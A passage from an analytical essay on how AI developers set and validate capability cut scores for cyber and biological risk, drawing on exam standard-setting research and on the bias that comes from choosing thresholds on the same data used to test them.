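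If there are really 400 gangs, the same $45 million allows a rise of only 7.5 points, to 32.5 per cent, and the cut score falls to about 28 minutes. Leading models could already solve most puzzles of up to 32 minutes at the time of the workshop, so miscounting the gangs would have changed the verdict on them. The simple formula also leaves out the possibility that more gangs might try because of a model.

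In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) deal with this uncertainty by asking experts for a range for each quantity, then running many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. This produces statements such as "if a model scores above X, we can be 90 per cent confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion". Errors in the ranges still carry through to the answer, but readers can see which quantity matters most.

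Anterola and colleagues work through the cyber case using point estimates. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion to that cost. To keep the addition below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release would give them. They acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and they set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero.

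Their proposed cut score doesn't depend on those dollar figures. Cybench was no use to them, because by 2026 the best models solved about 93 per cent of it. They chose a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and they would require stricter safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero. No model had completed it before 2026. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 attempts out of 10 and Mythos Preview in 6 out of 10, and they cite these results among their reasons for setting the cut score there. They also note that both models would have crossed it, but this isn't evidence for the cut score, because they set it with those results in view. For models tested later, it will have been set in advance.

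The rule also has a statistical weakness. The authors require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that the verdict doesn't depend on one lucky attempt, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. A model that completes the attack 5 per cent of the time would therefore have a 40 per cent chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. The authors are right to insist on fixing the number of attempts in advance, because under this rule it largely determines how strict the cut score is.

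In biology, Anterola and colleagues find that they cannot justify a cut score. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that nobody can observe how many people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Experts can still estimate the chance of success at each stage, from planning to release, and multiply the estimates together, but there are no outcomes to check the result against. Luca Righetti is more willing to quantify the risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) uses a simple model, built from historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events, to estimate risk from test results.

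Anterola and colleagues describe the biological cut score they would like. A model would cross it if simulations based on expert estimates showed, at the 90th percentile, that it multiplied the chance of a successful attack by more than a factor fixed in advance, such as two. The improvement would have to come from the stages that now hold attackers back, such as obtaining materials and delivering the weapon. Gains in planning, where tests are already saturated, wouldn't count, because Anterola and colleagues think they leave the overall chance unchanged. Their formula doesn't quite support this, since it multiplies the chances of success at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance. No panel has yet produced the estimates that this cut score needs.

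### Asking for the risk itself

A panel can skip the separate stages and estimate the overall risk for each possible test result. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) put such questions to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting. According to a summary from their organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*), the median expert estimated a 0.3 per cent chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then considered 13 possible AI capabilities. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

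Based on this answer, a developer that had decided to accept no more than 1 per cent could have adopted "matches the best team" as its cut score. It would have needed that cut score almost at once, because the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025, while the median participant had not expected any model to do so until after 2030. The experts gave the 1.5 per cent figure before they knew o3's score, so they could not have chosen it to fit that result.

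Their surprise makes the figure harder to interpret. An expert who expects a result after 2030 but is asked to suppose it arrives by early 2026 should also conclude that AI in general is advancing faster than expected. Part of the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent may reflect that conclusion rather than the danger of a model that knows how to fix experiments. Organisers who want a cut score could ask the experts to assume that the general pace of progress is unchanged.

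If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median forecast was 1.25 per cent, slightly below the figure for success on a written test, even though making a virus is much closer to the harm. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that the experts weren't distinguishing sharply between knowing and doing. The median fell to 0.4 per cent when they assumed compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and protection against attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Anyone who bases a cut score on forecasts like these should therefore state which protections they assume.

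The institute later tied its questions to laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine new results from a trial in which novices attempt basic tasks in molecular biology. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if half did. A developer willing to let the risk double from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent would set its cut score at about 20 per cent of novices succeeding. The forecasters' answers converged after they had seen a real result and one another's forecasts, so a developer should record which answers were given beforehand.

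### Fixing the rules of a whole experiment

Amazon measured more directly how much a model helped people, and decided beforehand how much help would count. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a pre-release model that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants had a little scientific training but no completed degree in the relevant field. Each played an attacker, which the paper calls a "red team", and wrote a plan for a given target on a limited budget. The aim was to cause at least 100 casualties in the chemical, biological and radiological domains, and to acquire and smuggle material in the nuclear domain.

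One group had only an internet search engine. Another had the model from the start. A third wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The study could therefore measure both how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve one. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime graded each plan without knowing whether a model had contributed, and the organisers removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me". If two graders differed widely, another grader joined them.

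Some of the paper's counts don't match. Gupta and colleagues give the number of red teams as 527, but the groups in their table of results add up to 531. They report 67 expert graders in one place and 46 technical plus 32 operational experts, or 78, in another. The second mismatch is probably due to double counting, since they note that the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, and counting those 11 only once gives exactly 67. They also number the criteria differently between sections and, in a note under the results, assign the 70 per cent cut-off to the wrong criterion. None of this alters the main findings, but the study's value lies in rules fixed beforehand, so readers need to be sure which rule is meant each time.

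A domain had to pass four criteria before the researchers would conclude that the model gave dangerous help.

| Criterion | Cut score | Domains that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | A statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, both from scratch and in revision | Radiological |
| Expert-level instruction | Graders rate at least 10% as expert level | All four (19% to 69%) |
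| Scientific instruction | Present in more than 70% of cases | All four (96% to 98%) |
| Reliability | Estimated chances of success above historical rates | Radiological; chemical on one of two measures |

Only the radiological domain met all four criteria. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and in follow-up tests under the same criteria, the model no longer crossed the threshold.

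The rule for material uplift has two parts. A significance test, at the 5 per cent level and adjusted for the number of comparisons, guards against counting differences produced by chance alone. A minimum difference of 10 per cent of the scale excludes differences that are real but trivial, such as half a point on a ten-point scale. This minimum works badly for outcomes that are very unlikely to begin with. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, it requires an increase of ten percentage points, so a model that raised the chance of mass casualties from 1 to 9 per cent would not meet it, even though the outcome would be nine times as likely.

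Gupta and colleagues chose the cut-offs of 10 per cent for expert-level instruction and 70 per cent for scientific instruction in discussion with experts. They do not report the reasons or what the experts had seen by then. A dated record of the discussion would have been useful. The second criterion was almost certain to be met anyway, because a conversation counted as scientific instruction if a single response contained one word from a list like "procedure" or "steps" and one from a list like "gram" or "liter". Almost any conversation about chemistry would qualify, and so would many about baking.

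The reliability criterion is arguably the most independent, because its cut scores come from past attacks. In a historical database, 214 of 387 chemical plots led to the use of an agent, so the graders' average estimate of successful delivery had to reach 55 per cent, but it was only 11 per cent. For radiological plots the figure was 3 of 42, which set the cut score at 7 per cent, and the model-assisted plans averaged 23 per cent.

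These cut scores do not depend on the model, but the less often attackers have succeeded in the past, the easier the scores are for a model to cross. The radiological plans would have fallen far short of the chemical cut score. The samples are also small. Three cases in 42 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.5 to 19.5 per cent, though the result of 23 per cent is above that range. The database had no biological attacks with 100 or more casualties, so the researchers used the four with ten or more to set a cut score of 4 per cent, which they describe as a reasonable upper bound. Choosing an upper bound is lenient, since a higher cut score is harder to cross, and the biological plans fell below it at 2.6 per cent.

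The results for expert-level instruction raise the question of circularity. All four domains passed, and Gupta and colleagues then described expert-level instruction as "a baseline capability, not a differentiator". They kept the cut score and recorded the passes, so they did not formally revise the criterion, but they changed what a pass means. A pass had been one of four signs of danger before the study, but afterwards it was something to expect of any such model, and the verdict depended on the remaining criteria.

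The researchers may be right that the criterion was too easy. But the model may also be able to teach novices as well as an expert could, which the criterion was meant to detect and Amazon's own safety framework warns about. The passes fit both explanations. Rating the plans written with only a search engine on the same scale could have helped to separate them, but the researchers applied this criterion only to work done with the model. If a fifth of the search-engine plans had also reached expert level, a pass at 10 per cent would clearly mean little.

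The ratings did differentiate between domains to some extent. The share of plans rated at expert level was 69 per cent for chemical and 68 for radiological, against 26 for nuclear and 19 for biological. A cut score of 50 per cent would have separated the first two domains from the last two. Nobody can use that number to judge this model, because it comes from this model's results, but Amazon could write it into the plan for the next one.

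## What expert panels do when they are shown results

Most capability panels see test results at some point, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much the results influenced the experts' judgments. Examination boards have had the same problem for decades. They ask panels of experts to choose pass marks, often show them how candidates performed, and then let them revise their choices. Researchers have measured how the experts respond to the results, in some studies by mixing false results with the true ones.

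### The Angoff method

The best-known way of setting a pass mark is named after William Angoff, who described it in two paragraphs and a footnote of a 1971 handbook chapter on other topics. According to *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges* (Peabody, 2014), Angoff credited the idea to a colleague, Ledyard Tucker. The panel members, whom exam researchers call judges, imagine a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. For each question, they estimate what percentage of such borderline candidates would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these scores across judges becomes the pass mark.

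Here is an invented exam with five questions and three judges. The last column gives the borderline candidates' actual results, which the judges have not yet seen.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 87% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 70% | 63% | 70% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 47% | 35% |
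| 5 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| Expected score | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Judge A's estimates add up to 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 3.2, and the panel's pass mark is 3 out of 5.

Panels usually make more than one round of estimates. *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition* (Katz, 2019) describes the common order. The panelists take the test themselves, agree on what a borderline candidate can do, practise the method and make their first estimates independently. They then discuss those estimates and get feedback, which may include how hard candidates found each question, before estimating again.

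A capability panel could set a cut score the same way. In the running example of a 100-question test on fixing laboratory procedures, the experts chose 60 as roughly what a trained scientist would score. They could instead estimate how often a scientist just skilled enough to guide a novice would answer correctly, for each question. That takes longer, but it produces 100 separate estimates that other people can check.

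### Why boards show judges the results

Judges are not very good at this task. Peabody's review of the research lists studies in which they underestimated borderline candidates, studies in which they overestimated them, and one in which they were too pessimistic about easy questions and too optimistic about hard ones. A 1993 report for the US National Academy of Education examined how panels had used the method for a national survey of what schoolchildren know. It called the method "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges might be unable to form a clear idea of a borderline pupil or keep it in mind (recounted in Cizek, 1996, *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*). Several specialists replied that the report had misrepresented the research.

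In two studies that Peabody reviews, discussion brought judges' estimates closer to one another but no closer to the candidates' real results. The estimates began to follow the real difficulty of the questions only after the judges had seen the data.

We would expect that improvement if the data helped the judges think, but also if the judges simply copied the data. *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (Clauser, Mee and colleagues, 2009) describes the resulting dispute. Some researchers regard the need for data as a fatal flaw, because if experts can estimate the results only after seeing them, it isn't clear why a board should ask experts at all. Others think experts should combine the data with their own judgement, but worry that they will give the data too much weight.

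Copying is especially harmful when the data already contain the old pass mark, which is common. Few candidates score exactly at the borderline, so organisers often calculate how such candidates would do. In the exams that Peabody studied, they used the formula

chance of a correct answer = e^(*b* − *d*) / (1 + e^(*b* − *d*)),

where *b* is the ability that the current pass mark requires and *d* is the difficulty of the question. If *d* equals *b*, the judges see a figure of 50 per cent, and for a question one unit easier they see 73 per cent. Had the board set its pass mark one unit higher, they would have seen 73 and 88 per cent for the same two questions. A judge who copies every figure therefore arrives back at the current pass mark, whatever it is. Peabody calls this a "self-fulfilling prophecy" when the judge lacks the expertise to do anything else. A developer would create the same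 circle by telling its panel how models "above the cut score" had answered each question.

### What judges did with false figures

Clauser, Mee and colleagues ran two studies with judges for a medical licensing exam. The judges could change their estimates after reviewing data on how candidates had done, including the share who chose each answer and the success rate in each tenth of the candidates, ranked by overall score. In one study, the researchers randomly raised or lowered the borderline candidates' success rate on about half the questions by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 standard deviations. In the other, they replaced the data for half the questions with data from other questions. In both studies, the judges changed their estimates substantially whether or not the data had been altered.

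The swapped results test the judges' expertise more severely than the random shifts do. Peabody notes that the random shifts produced fairly small changes, which a judge might reasonably have accepted. Figures taken from another question contain no information about the question the judge is rating, and an expert with a firm view of its difficulty should have questioned many of them. Nobody had warned the judges about the altered data, and it is usually sensible to trust real exam data over one's own guess. But once the judges relied on the data, their revised estimates were no longer much of a check on it.

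In *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013) told three panels of judges that some of the figures were wrong, without saying which, and asked them to use a figure only if they believed it. These judges relied on the data less than those in similar earlier studies, but the accuracy of a figure still made little difference to how much they changed their judgements. The instructions seem to have made them more sceptical of all the data without making them better at spotting the errors, although the researchers compared them with earlier panels rather than with a randomly chosen group that got no warning.

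A more extreme test happened by accident during a real exercise for a doctors' certification exam. The organisers reversed the figures they showed the judges, so a question that 90 per cent of borderline candidates would get right appeared as one that 10 per cent would. Each of the 46 judges worked alone online and rated 120 questions. The first two figures they saw were 7 and 20 per cent instead of 93 and 80.

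Six judges followed the false figures closely, with final estimates that correlated with them at 0.65 to 0.94. The correlation rose by at least 0.1 for 36 of the 46 judges, so at least 30 outside this group also moved noticeably towards the false figures. The average correlation rose from −0.10 to 0.21. Peabody, who reports the episode, therefore seems too generous in concluding that the other judges ignored the figures almost entirely. These numbers need some caution, because Peabody gives slightly negative starting correlations with both the true and the inverted figures, when one should be the exact opposite of the other. The average estimate did not change significantly, so a board that looked only at averages might have missed the error.

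The doctors also answered each question before rating it. Those who got it wrong then changed their estimate by 6.7 points on average, compared with 5.5 points for those who got it right. The gap is small, but it suggests that experts rely more on the data when they can't do the work themselves. Many members of a capability panel will be in that position, since few people are equally good at virology, laboratory technique and explaining both to a beginner.

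### Showing only part of the data

Organisers can also control how much the judges see. Peabody summarises two 2013 studies in which the same research group divided judges at random. Some saw only what share of candidates had chosen each answer, while others also saw the success rate in each tenth of the candidates. The judges with the fuller data gave final estimates that were closer to the real results and further from their own first estimates.

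Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that the extra data caused the difference. The effect is also easy to explain. A judge who knows roughly which tenth the borderline candidates fall into can look up the answer, while a judge who knows only the share of all candidates who chose correctly still has to work part of it out.

The two groups' first estimates, made before anyone saw data, agreed with each other more closely than with the real results. So judges who haven't influenced one another can still share a mistaken idea of what is difficult, perhaps because they trained in similar places.

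Hoffman and colleagues (2010) gave judges real data without revealing the difficulty of the questions to be rated. They marked the rating scale with sample questions of known difficulty, and judges placed each new question on it by comparison. The average estimates correlated with the real difficulty at between 0.65 and 0.73. A capability panel could similarly compare a new model's abilities with those of two or three thoroughly studied older models, without seeing the new model's score.

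### A changed pass mark or a narrower disagreement

Suppose the judges in the five-question example discarded their own estimates and copied the last column. Each would arrive at 3.0, so the disagreement between 2.8 and 3.2 would disappear while the pass mark stayed the same. The panel would appear to have kept its standard and reached a consensus. Boards therefore need to report separately how far the pass mark moved, how far the judges converged and how far they followed the data on each question.

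The pass mark and the spread of judges' estimates often change by different amounts. Cizek reproduces the estimates of 13 judges for ten questions over two rounds. Between rounds, the average rose only from 72.6 to 73.8 per cent, but the range of the judges' individual averages narrowed from 57–82 per cent to 63–79 per cent.

*The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores* (Margolis and Clauser, 2014), the largest study of real panels, analysed 18 panels for three medical licensing exams. The pass mark changed significantly in every panel after the judges saw data on examinees' performance, and in most panels the change altered the failure rate by more than a trivial amount. Disagreement among the judges generally fell. No panel reviewed the questions a second time without the data, so part of the change may have come from the second look alone.

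The pass marks did not all move in the same direction, but this is weak evidence that the judges did more than match their estimates to the data, as Margolis (2011) inferred in an earlier dissertation on the same 18 panels. If one panel starts out too strict and another too lenient, perfect copying will lower the first panel's pass mark and raise the second's. To rule out copying, researchers have to check on single questions whether judges resisted figures they had good reason to doubt, as the experiments with false data did.

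Pass rates have a milder effect than question-by-question data. In *The Effect of Examinee Pass/Fail Information on the Level of Passing Score*, Saunders and Linton (1985) showed 161 judges on seven tests how many people would pass at each possible mark. The average pass mark did not move consistently, but the spread of the judges' marks shrank, and the judges with the most extreme marks revised them the most. Some of these larger revisions would have occurred even if the judges had learned nothing, because an unusually high or low first answer tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. But this can't explain why the whole spread shrank, so the judges probably took account of the pass rates or of one another.

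*Effect of Trainee Performance Data on Standard-Setting Judgments* (Prenner, McGaghie and colleagues, 2018) reports a pass mark that hardly changed after the judges saw results. Twelve hospital doctors set the mark for a 35-question test on reading heart monitors, based on what a well-prepared trainee should know rather than what a borderline one would. They chose 86.2 per cent without data and 86.9 per cent after seeing how trainees did in a pilot. Both figures meant 31 correct answers, which most of the pilot group did not reach.

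Prenner and colleagues conclude that the data did not affect the pass mark. That is fair for the total, because increases and decreases in the doctors' estimates for individual questions roughly cancelled out, but the data did affect those estimates. On the four questions where the doctors raised their estimates most, an average of 97.5 per cent of trainees had answered correctly, compared with only 49.5 per cent on the four where they lowered them most. The doctors were least influenced by the data on questions that they thought every trainee must get right, where they took poor results only as evidence that the teaching had failed. Capability panels might likewise hold more firmly to a cut score if they decide beforehand which few abilities would be alarming in any model.

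### Putting the pass rate into the formula

Some exam boards let results influence the pass mark and use a formula to decide how much. They do so because neither a fixed pass mark nor one set by the group's performance works well. Cohen-Schotanus compared these two practices at Dutch universities. At Groningen, where the pass mark was fixed at 60 per cent, between 17 and 97 per cent of students failed, depending on the test. At Maastricht, where the pass mark depended on how the group did, about 17 per cent failed each time, but the pass mark varied between 15 and 46 per cent.

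In the Hofstee method, which Willem Hofstee published in 1983, each judge gives four numbers: the lowest and highest acceptable pass marks, and the lowest and highest acceptable failure rates. Suppose the averages are 50 and 70 per cent for the pass mark and 5 and 25 per cent for the failure rate. The organisers draw a straight line from the strictest mark with the fewest failures (70, 5) to the most lenient mark with the most failures (50, 25), and find where it meets the real results. The mark and the failure rate add up to 75 everywhere on this line, so if 15 per cent of candidates scored below 60, the pass mark is 60. Sometimes the line and the results don't meet. If only 2 per cent of candidates scored below 70, for example, no pass mark satisfies the panel's conditions.

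In the Beuk method, which dates from 1984, each judge gives one pass mark and one expected pass rate. Suppose the pass marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 4, and the expected pass rates average 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 8, but only 68 per cent of candidates reach 60. The organisers draw a line through the panel's averages (60, 80) with a slope equal to the ratio of the standard deviations, 8/4 = 2, so each point off the pass mark goes with two points off the pass rate. If 72 per cent of candidates reach 56, the line meets the results there, and the pass mark drops from 60 to 56. The pass rate moves further, from 80 to 72 per cent, because the judges disagreed more about it.

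That rule treats agreement as a sign of what the judges care about. *A Critical Look into the Beuk Standard-Setting Method* (2020) calls this a key assumption that nobody had fully tested, and tests it by asking judges directly how much weight each of their answers should get. The assumption would be dangerous for a capability panel that had already seen a score. Its members might agree closely on a cut score because they had all seen the same result, and the formula would then give that cut score extra weight.

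A compromise based on pass rates has a worse fault when the candidates are AI models. Suppose next year's students in the Hofstee example do better, and only 10 per cent score below 65. The pass mark rises to 65, which is reasonable if the exam was easier. But if a developer set its cut score by the share of models it was willing to flag, the cut score would rise whenever models in general became more capable, which is when the developer most needs the warning.

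These methods are useful because the judges state their tolerance separately, and a fixed rule openly combines it with the results. Boards can also ask people outside the panel about their tolerance. In *Validity Evidence for USMLE Examination Cut Scores*, Winward, Margolis and colleagues (2010) asked about 15,000 members of nine groups what failure rates they would accept in US medical licensing exams. A developer could likewise ask outsiders how much extra risk they would tolerate.

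### How to run a capability panel

Exam boards can show their judges only how candidates did, but a developer can show its panel how trained scientists scored on the same test. Those results help with the estimates that exam judges find so hard, and they don't depend on the model under assessment. A panel could therefore work in this order:

1. Each expert privately writes down an estimate for every question, or for the risk itself, before any discussion.
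2. The organisers show how trained scientists and older models did, and the experts revise their estimates. The developer fixes the cut score from this round.
3. The experts see the new model's results and give a final estimate of how dangerous it is.
4. The developer publishes the estimates from every round, including the spread.

The private estimates are likely to be the least accurate, and a developer shouldn't base its safeguards on them alone. They are useful as a record of what the experts thought before anything could sway them. If the experts' estimate rises from 2 per cent before the test to 10 per cent after it, as in the earlier example, the developer should act on the 10 per cent. But readers who see both figures can tell how much of the final estimate came from the score.

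Organisers can find out how strongly their experts follow results by planting some false ones, as the exam researchers did. For each question they would calculate

weight on the data = (final estimate − first estimate) / (figure shown − first estimate).

An expert who first says 70 per cent, sees a false figure of 40 and settles on 55 has moved half of the way to that figure, and so has given it a weight of one half. If the average weight is the same for true and false figures, the experts are not checking the figures against what they know. A developer should run this exercise on an old model, because nobody should make decisions about a current danger using results that the organisers know to be wrong. The developer should tell the experts afterwards which figures were false.

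For a live verdict, the developer could instead choose half the experts at random and withhold the score from them until they have answered. The difference between the halves estimates how much the score changed the panel's opinion, though the estimate will be rough with five people in each half. Separate panels are a further safeguard, because discussion makes people agree within a group but not between groups. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014) say in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results* that exam boards often use only one panel because several are expensive. Having experts work online and alone is cheaper and stops one forceful person from swaying the rest. Peabody describes an exercise of this kind that ended with 168 usable judges. Few developers could find that many specialists whom they would trust with dangerous material, but they could probably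 find more than an in-person panel could hold.

### Where exams and AI tests differ

An exam board may have thousands of candidates, so no single candidate has much effect on the data judges see. A developer has only a handful of models, and the most interesting result usually comes from the one being assessed. Clauser, Mee and colleagues measured the effects of data about large groups, so their findings don't show how experts respond to one striking score from one model. Such a score could sway experts more because it is vivid, or less because it might be a fluke.

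Exam judges have taught or supervised borderline candidates, yet they still estimate those candidates' results badly. Nobody has comparable experience of models that are only just dangerous. Exam judges also usually gain nothing from a particular pass mark, whereas experts who work for a developer, such as the staff Anthropic surveyed about its own model, may have a stake in the verdict.

A pass mark has no true value for judges to discover. The Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101* says that standards are "set rather than 'found'", and that a pass mark should be judged by whether it achieves its purpose with acceptable drawbacks. How much risk to tolerate is also a choice. But whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is a matter of fact, and a panel can be wrong about it even if it follows the procedure carefully. Exam researchers mostly measure whether judges are consistent, whether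 they agree with each other, and how closely their estimates match the difficulty of the questions. A capability panel could do well on all of these measures and still misjudge the danger.

Raising the mark also has opposite effects in the two fields. Prenner and colleagues describe a study in which judges learned that successive groups of trainees arrived better prepared, and that many could pass before being taught. The judges then raised the pass mark substantially. This was the cautious choice for a hospital, since it meant more training before anyone treated a patient. If a capability panel did the same as models improved, each increase in the cut score would let a more capable model through without stricter safeguards.

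## Testing a threshold on results that did not set it

A developer that has run laboratory trials on several models can choose the cut score that best separates the models that gave novices dangerous help from those that did not. If it then reports how well the cut score separates these same models as the accuracy of its test, the figure will usually be too high. The developer chose the cut score to fit these models' scores, which reflect luck as well as real differences.

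### How accurate a useless test can look

Suppose a test ranks models at random, regardless of how dangerous they are. If half of all new models are dangerous and half are safe, any cut score would classify 50 per cent of them correctly on average. Now suppose the developer tests three dangerous and three safe models, then picks the cut score that classifies the highest number of those six correctly.

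With a cut score above all six models' scores, the test classifies every model as safe, which is correct for three of them. As the cut score drops past one model at a time, the number of correct verdicts rises by one for each dangerous model it passes and falls by one for each safe model. Once the cut score is below all six, the test classifies every model as dangerous, which is again correct for three. The best cut score is wherever the number of correct verdicts is highest.

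Three dangerous and three safe models can come in 20 different orders, all equally likely if the test is useless. The peak is three correct verdicts in 5 of those orders, four in 9, five in 5 and six in 1. That averages 4.1 out of 6, so a worthless test will appear to be 68 per cent accurate. For *n* dangerous and *n* safe models,

expected apparent accuracy = 1/2 + (4ⁿ / C(2*n*, *n*) − 1) / (4*n*),

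where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of possible orders. The derivation counts the orders in which the number of correct verdicts rises at least *k* above its starting point. Take one of these, and from the moment it first reaches *k*, swap every later dangerous model for a safe one and the reverse. The new sequence has *n* + *k* dangerous models and *n* − *k* safe ones, and each sequence of that kind arises exactly once, so there are C(2*n*, *n* + *k*) such orders. Adding these up for every *k* from 1 to *n* gives half of 4ⁿ − C(2*n*, *n*), because the 4ⁿ possible sequences consist of the evenly balanced ones and two mirror-image halves. Dividing by the number of orders gives the average rise, and dividing that by the 2*n* models gives the gain in accuracy.

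| Dangerous models | Safe models | Apparent accuracy of a useless test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 20 | 59% |
| 100 | 100 | 54% |

The illusion shrinks slowly, roughly halving each time the number of models quadruples. It also affects the earlier example of four models, where a cut score of 70 agreed with the novice trial on all four. Only one of the four was dangerous, so even a useless test would have had a one-in-four chance of ranking that model highest.

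Choosing among tests makes the problem worse. If a developer tries five unrelated useless tests on the same three dangerous and three safe models, and uses the best cut score for each test, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one test will sort five or more of the six models correctly.

### The same bias in medicine

Even a useful test looks more accurate than it is when its cut-off is chosen from the same data used to evaluate it. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated medical studies that did this in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. When both were really 84 per cent, the estimates were about 90 per cent in studies of 40 patients and about 86 per cent in studies of 200. A doctor relying on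 one of the smaller studies would expect the test to miss 10 in every 100 ill patients, when it would really miss 16.

The bias also appears in real patient data. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew many samples from a large pooled database and chose the best cut-off in each. Compared with a cut-off of 8 in the full database, samples of 100 people overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points, samples of 200 by 4.9, samples of 500 by 2.2, and samples of 1,000 by 1.8. Specificity stayed within one point at every sample size.

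The difference probably arises because most people in such samples are not depressed, so the cut-off is fitted to the small number who are. Dangerous models will probably be the smaller group in AI testing too, at least at first. If so, the results will overstate the share of dangerous models that the test catches, which is the figure a developer most needs to get right.

### When the diagnosis already includes the test

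Medical researchers use the term "incorporation bias" for a different fault, in which a test's result is part of the evidence for the diagnosis used to check the test. Suppose researchers measure how well a blood test detects heart failure by comparing its results with cardiologists' diagnoses, and the cardiologists read each patient's full record, including the blood test. The results will then agree with the diagnoses partly because they influenced them.

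A simple calculation gives the size of the effect. If a panel copies the test's verdict in a share *w* of cases and judges the rest correctly, a test with true accuracy *a* will appear to have accuracy

*w* + (1 − *w*) × *a*,

provided that the test is no better or worse in the cases the panel copies. For a useless test and a panel that copies 40 per cent of the time, this is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 per cent. A hundred more models would remove most of the bias from picking the best cut score, but the 70 per cent would stay where it is.

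In AI evaluation, the counterpart is a developer that checks its cut scores against its own past verdicts. If OpenAI's indicative thresholds had matched its Safety Advisory Group's verdicts nine times out of ten, that would be weak evidence that the thresholds were right, because the group uses the scores to reach its verdicts. Checking thresholds against expert risk estimates has the same problem if the experts had already read the scores, which is the double counting described earlier.

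Holding results back does not remove incorporation bias. If a developer set its cut score on six models and checked it on six others, the check would still be unreliable if the panel judging the second six had seen their test scores. The developer needs both held-out results and a panel that judges those models without using the test.

### Keeping some results back

Held-out results are results that an organisation keeps from whoever sets the threshold, so that it can test the threshold on them. If twelve models have been through both the written test and a novice trial, the procedure might go as follows.

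1. Someone outside the team that sets the threshold picks six models and locks their results away.
2. The team chooses a cut score using the other six. It writes the cut score down, with the number of errors that would make it think again.
3. The outsider applies the cut score to the locked results, once, and reports every verdict, including the wrong ones.

A test with no predictive value has at most a 1 in 64 chance of correctly sorting three dangerous and three safe held-out models if the threshold is fixed in advance. The chance rises to 1 in 20 if the developer can choose the threshold after seeing the scores. A good test can also fail this standard, since one that is right about 84 per cent of models will get all six right only 35 per cent of the time. If the developer requires only five correct, the good test passes 75 per cent of the time and the useless one, with its threshold still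 fixed in advance, at most 11 per cent.

Splitting the results leaves both halves small. One reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman wanted to explore a small part of the data and keep the larger part for testing. Gelman (2016) agreed that holding out only 20 per cent leaves too little data to evaluate a model, but he was unsure of the reader's remedy and noted that people usually use cross-validation instead.

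A developer can sometimes avoid the split by borrowing someone else's cut-off. Radiologists have tried to tell from the width of a faint spot on a lung scan whether it is an invasive cancer. *Predicting the Invasiveness of Pulmonary Adenocarcinomas in Pure Ground-Glass Nodules* reviewed their studies and rated all of them at high risk of bias in how they set their cut-offs, because none had fixed one in advance. The cut-offs for maximum diameter ranged from 8.5 to 17.2 millimetres. The reviewers then applied cut-offs from the earlier studies to a new group of patients, so all of the new data could serve as a test.

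The review also found high cut-offs, from 14.0 to 16.4 millimetres, in three studies that left out small spots. Cut-offs that high could lead doctors to miss more cancers. An AI developer could make the same mistake by setting its cut score using only its strongest recent models.

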